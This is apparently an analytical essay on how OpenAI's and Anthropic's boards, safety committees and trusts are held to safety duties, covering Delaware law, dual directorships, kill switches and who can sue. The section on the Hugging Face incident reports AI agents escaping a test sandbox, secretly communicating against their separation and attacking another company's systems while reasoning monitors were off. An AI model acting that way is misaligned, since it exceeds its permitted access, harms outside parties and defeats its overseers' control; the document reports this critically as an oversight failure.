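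Directors can also still consider profit as a means to the mission. OpenAI needs revenue to pay for research, some of it on safety, and a director may honestly believe that a poorer OpenAI would fall behind a less careful rival. The clause forbids a director to argue that shareholders deserve a return, but it does not clearly forbid the argument that humanity needs OpenAI to make money. OpenAI's *Our structure* encourages this reasoning by describing a company whose mission and commercial success "advance together", and a director who believes that they always do will rarely see a conflict between them.

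The wording of the mission matters for the same reason. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the deal, criticizes OpenAI for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The memorandum ties the PBC to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the mission's wording elsewhere would not by itself change the duty. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that mission as including "safe development and distribution" of AGI. On this reading, directors would have to treat safety as part of the mission, but they could still weigh it against the other benefits of AI.

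### The Safety and Security Committee

The attorneys general did not leave the clause to the PBC's directors alone. They also required OpenAI to keep the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the nonprofit, whose directors must further the mission in everything they do. Under the memorandum, the committee can:

- oversee and review how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models
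- approve or refuse the PBC's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit
- require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting the release of a model, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The last power is the most important because it lets the committee refuse a release even if the model has passed its tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the capability levels at which the company must add safeguards, and without this power, OpenAI's managers could point to a passed test as a reason to release.

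Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the restructuring. He may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get and anything else they receive on safety. He can therefore learn of a risky plan before a decision is made, provided that someone tells the PBC's board about it.

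Two documents would show how far the committee's powers extend: a September 2024 resolution by the nonprofit's board and the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. Not For Private Gain (2026), in an assessment of the first ten months, reported that OpenAI had published neither.

### Which decisions the clause covers

The memorandum never defines "safety and security issues". Under the memorandum, the term includes whatever the committee's members do in that role, but the committee's right of approval covers actions "relating to safety and security", so the definition is circular. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained its interpretation by September 2026.

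Releasing a model that can break into computer systems is clearly a safety issue, and setting the price of a subscription normally isn't. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so decisions about training and internal testing must count too. Decisions that affect safety only indirectly are harder to classify. The coalition has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also regretted that the attorneys general had not expressly extended the clause to lobbying, where a company might oppose a safety law because compliance would cost money.

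Staff reorganisations are another awkward case. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, managers could present such a change as ordinary streamlining. But changing the team that tests for catastrophic risk changes safety practices, so on any natural reading of the memorandum the directors should disregard shareholders' interests when deciding on it.

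A sensible test would be whether a decision could materially change the chance or scale of serious harm. This would cover decisions about the preparedness team, the Pentagon contract and some lobbying, but not most decisions about pricing, marketing or office leases. It would also cover a choice between two model designs if one made the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Even a good test works only if someone applies it. Managers usually prepare the papers for board meetings, and if they present a question as product planning, directors may balance the interests without noticing that the clause applies. Kolter's seat as an observer partly addresses this, because he can object during the meeting. OpenAI could do more by publishing a definition and letting the committee decide doubtful cases.

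### Whether the statute allows it

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance three interests, but OpenAI's clause forbids them to consider one of these, shareholders' returns, on safety issues. A shareholder who lost money through a long delay could argue that a charter cannot override a mandatory rule. Section 361 would support that argument, because it gives the PBC rules precedence over the rest of the corporate code where the two differ.

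The memorandum instead describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), under which the board manages the corporation unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can also decide who performs the board's statutory duties, which are to be performed "to such extent" as it provides. Balancing is one of those duties, so the charter can arguably limit it by excluding safety issues. This reading stretches the section somewhat, because the section deals mainly with who runs a company, and OpenAI's clause leaves the same directors in charge while changing what they may consider.

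The wording of section 365(a) may offer a better defence. It requires the board to manage the business in a manner that balances the three interests, but does not say that the board must balance them in every decision. OpenAI pursues returns when it sells subscriptions, signs contracts and raises capital, so the business as a whole can still reflect a balance if the board ignores returns when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Investors can also read the charter before they buy shares, so a judge would have little reason to protect them from it. The clause will probably stand, although a judge might read it narrowly to avoid a conflict with the statute.

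If a judge did strike down the provision, OpenAI's directors would still have the normal freedom of a public benefit corporation's board to put safety first, but they would no longer be required to.

A more practical problem is that, after *Drakes Landing*, the safe harbour may protect only directors who informed themselves about all three interests. Directors who follow OpenAI's clause to the letter might decline to look at what a delay would cost shareholders, and a plaintiff could then argue that they had lost the safe harbour. If they study the figures to keep it, someone could accuse them of considering a forbidden interest.

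Directors can probably avoid the problem by receiving the figures and recording that they gave them no weight. A court should also be reluctant to punish directors for obeying the company's charter in good faith. But once directors have seen the figures, nobody can be sure the figures didn't influence their decision.

### Directors who sit on both boards

Almost every director of the nonprofit is also a director of the PBC. These people owe different duties depending on which board they are acting for:

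| Type of decision | Duty as a nonprofit director | Duty as a PBC director |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or security | Further the mission | Consider only the mission |
| Anything else | Further the mission | Balance the mission, shareholders' returns and the interests of people affected |

The clause's great advantage is that the two duties coincide on pure safety questions. They differ on commercial questions, and Delaware law does not relax either duty because a director holds two posts. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who served both a parent company and its subsidiary owed each company their full loyalty.

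Decisions that involve both safety and profit are the hardest. Suppose a customer offers OpenAI $1 billion for a version of a model with weaker monitoring. Directors who sit on both boards can first decide whether weaker monitoring would be acceptable for humanity, without considering the $1 billion. If it would not, they refuse at any price. If it would, the PBC's board can balance the interests in the usual way when it negotiates the price and contract length.

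This method fails when safety is a matter of degree. If the board has to divide computing power between safety research and new products, giving more to one leaves less for the other. Treating the whole budget as a safety issue would apply the mission-only rule to most of what OpenAI does, while treating it as a commercial issue would leave the clause with little effect. Instead, the nonprofit's committee could consider only the mission when setting a minimum for safety research, and the PBC's board could then balance interests when allocating the rest. The memorandum doesn't require this, but it would give directors a rule they could follow.

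A harder problem is that directors can't forget what they know. A director who has just heard about a $1 billion offer may persuade themselves that weaker monitoring is safe enough. The memorandum's main remedy is for the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers to give annual training to directors who sit on both boards. Training may help directors recognise a conflict of interest, but the conflict will remain. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart.

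Directors may also have interests of their own. Not For Private Gain noted that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The words "any other interest" should stop them from considering those companies' needs when they decide a safety issue. The nonprofit holds a large stake in the PBC, so the clause should also bar the argument that a higher share price would give the nonprofit more to spend on charity, unless a director presents that as a benefit to the mission. The cleanest solution would be to leave mixed questions to directors who serve only the nonprofit, but for most of the first year Kolter was the only such director.

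### The committee has delayed some models

Kolter gave the best public evidence of how the committee works when he testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. On many other occasions it had asked for more information or data before its final review, which had also held up a release. He said nobody had objected.

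The testimony counts against the view that the committee is a rubber stamp. It came from the committee's chair, but he gave it in court, and delaying a valuable product costs money. Still, the coalition could not establish when or why the delays took place. The nonprofit's board defined the committee's powers in September 2024, so one or both delays may predate the clause. Their length is also unknown, and a committee that can win a two-week delay without an argument may not be able to win a six-month one.

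OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). One would expect both decisions from a board that put the mission first, but an ordinary board might have made them too, since customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI was under heavy political pressure at the time. Neither article describes the committee's part in the decisions.

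### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious test of the arrangement came in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped their isolated test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events largely from reports by OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

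There had been warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company's monitors for reading its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations, and OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week after the attack.

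Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause because of this and other incidents. "Potentially" is right because bad security is not enough to show a breach. A critic would need evidence that directors or committee members weighed shareholders' interests, or some other forbidden interest, in a safety decision. Employees seem to have made the decisions on 27 June and 7 July, and the coalition says it does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier problems or had any role.

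That uncertainty points to a weakness in the clause. It controls which reasons directors may act on, so it does little when a decision never reaches them. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, did not help here either, because the agents escaped during testing. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models. It could have insisted on monitoring for every dangerous evaluation, and on being told immediately when agents got around their restrictions.

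OpenAI's response gives some support to its claim that safety comes first. It called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot", said the committee would oversee its investigation, and announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and slow its training in the meantime. It also said it would update the Preparedness Framework, which dated from April 2025. The coalition replied that the update should have come first. The framework was meant to set out safeguards before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, yet OpenAI designated its Astra model as critical for cybersecurity without updating the framework. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the incident.

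### Staff, directors and the missing report

A committee of part-time directors can't monitor the work of thousands of employees without help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff for overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The committee may still have support, because the PBC provides staff and other resources under an agreement that isn't public. But the available evidence is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that gives a nonprofit committee the final decision on dangerous models.

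Under the memorandum, the PBC must provide the services and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee is short of experts, the simplest explanation is that the board, most of whose members also direct the PBC, has not insisted that the PBC provide them.

The committee also depends on employees who are willing to bring it bad news. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals and OpenAI's explanation of them have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are parties to a dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating, but if they are right about their colleagues, the committee will learn less about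 risks inside the company.

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, to its board and to the committee. He does not sit on the PBC's board. The memorandum required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and his appointment came several weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk, and said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

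*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, because only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve on its board alone. That criticism is fair for the full board, where the other nine can outvote them, but less so for the committee. There, an expert who owes no duty to the PBC's shareholders may have more influence than one would expect from the count, because he can question OpenAI's technical claims in a way that most company directors cannot.

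The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. An ordinary Delaware PBC only has to send its shareholders a statement every two years. Not For Private Gain had found no such report as of September 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. The coalition has asked that the report cover how OpenAI defines a safety issue, when the committee has used its powers, what staff the committee has, and how directors handle their two loyalties.

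OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would start examining the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Outsiders may learn more from these assessments, since the four organisations may be able to tell whether the safeguards work. But someone would have to see the minutes of the board and the committee to find out whether directors ignored shareholders' interests when they approved those safeguards.

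## Can a body that appoints the directors hold them to the duty?

To prove that OpenAI's directors broke the mission-only clause, a critic would have to show which interests they considered when they made a decision. But a body with the power to dismiss directors can replace them if it thinks they are neglecting safety, without going to court or showing that they broke the law. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has this power over the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has it over most of Anthropic's board. The power to dismiss is probably the best tool either company has for keeping directors to their duty. However, OpenAI's nonprofit had to back down after it dismissed the chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust.

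### How Anthropic's trust works

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and it holds Class T stock in Anthropic. This stock carries no right to profits, but it gives the trust the right to elect and remove certain directors.

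Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust could choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. By October 2026 the trust filled four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

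Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who included the heads of a think tank and two global health and development charities. Another, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined later, and Anthropic presented his appointment as adding economic judgment to the trust. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so they would lose no money if a delay hurt shareholders.

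Suppose Anthropic's managers planned to release a model before finishing its safety tests. The trustees can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. They also receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If the directors they had elected would not stop the release, the trustees could remove them and elect others. The new majority could then postpone the release or replace the chief executive. The trustees could not take either step directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out about replacing the chief executive.

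The trust's purpose is to make sure that Anthropic responsibly strikes the balance its directors are required to strike, and it does not turn their duty into one of putting safety first. Trustees who demanded safety whatever the effect on the other interests being balanced would arguably be breaking the trust's terms.

But the trustees can choose who does the balancing, which matters a great deal when the law doesn't say how much weight to give each interest. In the earlier example of a $500 million delay, a court would accept a director's decision to release the model as readily as a decision to wait. The trust could replace a director who chose to release it with one who would wait.

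### Control after the stock market listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

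| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
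| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of general votes, even if Anthropic issues more Class A stock, so public investors can't outvote them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 per cent. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can therefore normally decide.

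This leaves the founders firmly in control of the seats that the trust does not fill. The prospectus says the trust's directors will make up a majority of the authorised seats, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the number at four of seven. It is less clear whether the trustees can freely choose all four. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, describes one of the seats as "trickier" than the others. If the founders or other shareholders have any say over that seat, the trust can choose only three of the seven directors by itself, a minority.

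Even an undisputed right to four seats gives the trust little control if the trustees don't fill them. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported in October that his seat was still empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties. So the trust had no working majority for about five months, solely because its own trustees had not made an appointment.

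Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. According to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. This is an odd result for an arrangement meant to keep the board independent of management, although the trustees still elect their own directors whatever the committee thinks.

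### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers did not want to make it permanent before anyone had seen it work. Morley and colleagues describe a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Neither their account nor Anthropic's 2023 announcement gave the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, bases much of its doubt about the trust on this provision.

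The charter in force before the listing did not contain the override. According to loops, it allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the override now works differently from the investor safeguard its designers described. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company the trust is supposed to check, and with enough support from the other founders and the staff, they could remove that check. Outside investors probably couldn't do so without the founders. If the 50.1 per cent counts towards the supermajority, the other shareholders can't even reach a simple majority on their own.

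There are reasons to trust the founders and employees more than outside investors. The founders gave up some control when they created the trust, and Mowshowitz writes that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. But in September each founder held more than 241 million Class A shares (counting some stock options), worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Employees who have pledged shares also have a reason to want a high share price, since it means more money for their charities. A long halt in development would cost both groups a great deal of money, whether their own or what they have pledged to charity.

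The founders' control will eventually end. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the process begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time, but the trust keeps its Class T share, which may strengthen its position. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

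Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its stock. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, whoever ended up with the Class T share. They would therefore keep their balancing duty, but might no longer answer to anyone who wanted them to take it seriously.

### The OpenAI Foundation's power

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. Fried and Reiter note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the foundation appoints every director of the PBC, not just a majority, and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can also block individual decisions. Investors cannot vote to abolish the foundation or remove the directors it chooses.

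The two boards overlap almost completely, so most of the people who would decide whether to dismiss the PBC's directors for neglecting safety are themselves PBC directors. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have elected directors from outside the trust, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees could vote to remove either man without losing their own positions.

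OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety questions than Anthropic's do, but Anthropic's directors have a more independent supervisor. A developer could combine the two by writing a mission-only clause into its charter and letting people who don't serve on the company's board dismiss directors.

The foundation's position may also be less secure than it looks. A Fortune article (2026) on Fried and Reiter's paper quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

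### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

Fried and Reiter say that before OpenAI and Anthropic, only one company had let self-appointed guardians of a mission override its investors. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

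In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because they considered the licensee's sales inconsistent with the mission. Counter-boycotts followed, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever sued each other. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, and that its chief executive resigned.

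The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, and the independent directors could no longer impose costs on Unilever.

Fried and Reiter present this as a case of directors who did too much, but the directors also had too little power. They could make an announcement that hurt Unilever, but they could not stop Unilever from making its own deal with the licensee. An AI developer's mission-controlling body would be in a similar position if it could forbid the release of a model but could not stop managers from licensing the technology to another company. Control over the parent's board, which Ben & Jerry's directors never had, would help to prevent this.

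### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the parent. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, apparently in part for safety reasons, and nobody had to prove in court that he had breached a duty. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that one of the directors later said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

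The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year. If they had gone, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with about 70 staff, and most of its technical knowledge would have moved to a competitor with no duty to the mission. Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and their replacements came largely from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

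Fried and Reiter argue that the board nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and may have made the company less safe, since some of its reportedly most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies. The effect on safety is much harder to judge than the harm to investors, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had held firm or never acted, and the researchers might have left anyway.

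The episode does show that dismissal works only if the company can carry on afterwards. A body that might remove a chief executive should have a successor ready and be able to give employees a reason they will believe. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem, because the seven co-founders would still control the general votes and could probably take many employees with them if they left.

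### Too little, too much and the kill switch

Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little. Guardians gain nothing by being strict, and they work among founders, investors and employees who want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. If guardians have no money at stake and investors can't remove them, little stops them from making a very expensive mistake that might also damage the mission.

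For this reason Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure, which lets a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it elected. They call this override a "kill switch". Trustees who know about it should hesitate to start a fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's, and if they start one anyway, investors can remove them. Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy the kill switch.

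The evidence is thin, since it comes from two crises at three companies. A kill switch would have made little difference in November 2023, when employees forced the board to retreat faster than shareholders could have organised a vote. Fried and Reiter wrote before the October filing. If Mowshowitz has read that filing correctly, investors can't use the switch without the founders, so it protects investors less than Fried and Reiter hoped.

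The more serious objection is that shareholders are most likely to use the kill switch when the trust makes a large demand, which is when people outside the company most need its protection. At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. A delay that cost $2 billion would reduce that by less than 0.2 per cent, and nobody would organise a vote to abolish the trust over it. But if the trust's directors stopped Anthropic from training more powerful models for three years and the company lost half its value, shareholders would lose $550 billion and have a strong reason to use the switch.

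The threat of removal will likewise make a trustee hesitate over a justified halt as well as a mistaken one. Both can cost shareholders the same amount, because most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. Fried and Reiter's argument is convincing if the main danger is reckless guardians, but much less so if it is a company that keeps going when it ought to stop.

Defenders of the switch can reply that supermajorities are hard to assemble. A public vote to abolish a safety trust during an argument over a dangerous model would also draw attention from regulators and journalists, and the trust's directors could act before the vote took place. These obstacles would be weaker if a few founders and employees who sided with them could supply most of the votes.

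A waiting period would be a better compromise. If a vote to end the trust took effect only after a year, shareholders could still remove trustees who kept making bad decisions, but they could not use the vote to cancel a six-month delay. The year would also give governments time to step in if the trustees had been right about the danger.

### Amoral drift

A social mission can also fade without any crisis. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies their theory to OpenAI and Anthropic.

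Hart and Zingales start with shareholders who care about other people. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a careful company and make it more profitable by cutting its safety work. One shareholder would gain $10,000 by selling, but she would give up $50,000 to stop the plan if the decision were hers alone. However, she owns a tiny fraction of the shares, and the chance that her choice decides the outcome is perhaps 1 in 10,000. Her responsibility for the harm therefore feels worth only $5 to her, and she sells. Thousands of other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds although most of them would have preferred it to fail.

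Directors can foresee a takeover bid, so they cut safety work themselves to keep the share price high enough to discourage one. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximise profit, so they may make the same cuts even when no bidder exists.

Anthropic's structure protects fairly well against a takeover. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 per cent of the general votes and could not elect the directors the trust appoints. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder could protect a company's mission through shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations.

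*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI developers have guarded against the wrong people. Its concern is "superstakeholders", groups that a developer can't do without and that also stand to profit from its growth, such as skilled employees who own shares and the technology companies that supply computing power. These groups can put pressure on a developer without votes, by threatening to leave or to withhold what it needs. At OpenAI in 2023, Microsoft and the employees had more influence than the board that was legally in charge.

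Anthropic's finances suggest that this pressure is strong. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and both supply Anthropic with cloud computing. Their Class N shares have no general votes, but Anthropic would struggle to train or run its models without their data centres. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year. Anthropic would earn slightly less than that, $67.8 billion, in a year at its third-quarter rate, so its board has to think hard before holding back a product.

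On the other hand, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the offering. It could survive a pause of several months, and the listing has made one more affordable in the short run. On the day trading began, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise carries some weight because he and the other founders can't easily be outvoted, but it doesn't remove the commitments to suppliers and would not bind a later chief executive.

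Fried and Reiter want guardians to fear investors a little, so that they don't act rashly. But if the amoral drift argument is right, guardians already feel plenty of pressure from employees and suppliers, and the kill switch, a formal power to remove them, adds to it. The drift argument seems closer to the facts at OpenAI, where the board gave way even though no such power existed.

### Who oversees the trustees

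Any body that supervises directors may itself become careless. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so they judge one another every year. Before appointing a new trustee, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the trustees make the decision. Short terms let them quickly replace a colleague who is unsuitable, but also one who is merely difficult.

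Research on companies that foundations own or control, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, is mildly encouraging. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that these companies have done relatively well financially and that the structure may help them keep to a mission. It seems to help when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers and have a strong sense that they are in effect the owners. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its managers, but they may find it harder to think like owners because they serve one-year terms and have no stake in the company. Two of the original five had already left without being replaced when the chapter appeared.

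The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglect, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These plaintiffs might sue trustees who damaged the business, but, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out, they are very unlikely to sue trustees who let the company take a profitable risk with other people's safety.

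The trustees could make up for some of this by publishing an annual account of their work. It could state how long any seat was vacant, what information they asked Anthropic for and whether Anthropic refused any of it. Anthropic could go further and let an organisation with no shares, such as a university or a safety institute, enforce the trust's purpose against trustees who neglect it.

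## Who outside the company could go to court?

Very few people outside an AI developer can sue over its directors' neglect of safety unless the company gives them that right. Anthropic could let an outside organisation enforce its trust, but it doesn't have to. When a charity controls the company, as at OpenAI, state attorneys general can act, and donors to the charity can sometimes sue too. Attorneys general can also sue any developer that deceives or endangers the public. Almost everyone else can sue only after a model has injured them.

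### Why humanity is a difficult claimant

Suppose OpenAI's directors approved a dangerous model to please shareholders. They would have broken the mission-only clause and slightly raised the risk to everyone in the world. But a nurse in Leeds who sued could not show that she had lost anything, or that the directors owed her more than they owed anyone else. Federal courts in the United States turn away plaintiffs who have no concrete injury of their own. Delaware's PBC statute would not help her either, since directors owe her no duty merely because the company's conduct affects her.

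Judges have a good reason to be strict about who can sue. If anyone could sue for humanity, a judge would have no basis for deciding which plaintiffs represented it. One group would ask a court to block a model because it might help terrorists, and another, perhaps equally sincere, would ask for a faster release because patients were waiting for new drugs. A competitor could also pay for a lawsuit just to slow the company down.

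Someone whom a model has injured can sue the developer for negligence or under product liability law, and the threat of such suits gives developers a commercial reason to be careful. But these cases turn on whether the company's conduct or product caused the injury, not on whether the board put profit first, and they come too late to stop a release. The other routes are as follows:

| Who sues | What they must show | What a court can order |
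|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, under charity law | A charity's directors misused its assets or neglected its purpose | Compliance, return of assets, removal of directors |
| Attorney general, under consumer or nuisance law | The company deceived or endangered the public | New practices, penalties, surrender of profits |
| Donor | The charity broke the conditions of a gift | Compliance, return of assets to charitable use |
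| Third-party beneficiary | The parties to a contract intended the plaintiff to benefit, and one of them broke it | Performance or damages |
| Creditor | The company is insolvent and its directors breached a duty to it | Payment to the company |
| Shareholder | The directors breached a duty to the company | Payment to the company, or an order to the directors |

### Attorneys general and charities

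A charity has no shareholders, and the people it helps are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. English and American law therefore let the attorney general go to court on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". The attorney general is elected by the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people.

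An attorney general can sue if a charity's directors disregard its purpose or spend its assets on something else. A court can then forbid a transaction, order the directors to restore the money or, in a serious case, remove them. California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, which is why OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of two states in 2025.

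This power covers the OpenAI Foundation but reaches the PBC only indirectly. If the PBC's directors ignored the mission-only clause and the foundation kept them in office, an attorney general could sue the foundation's directors for failing to supervise them. The two boards overlap, so the directors being sued would largely be the same people who had ignored the clause. Anthropic has no charity above it, so an attorney general probably can't use charity law against it.

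Nobody can make an attorney general sue, so even groups that know a great deal about an AI developer can only ask. Before OpenAI's restructuring, a petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website called for California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the plan and sue to halt it. He negotiated with OpenAI instead. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project later asked him for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the foundation was keeping its commitments.

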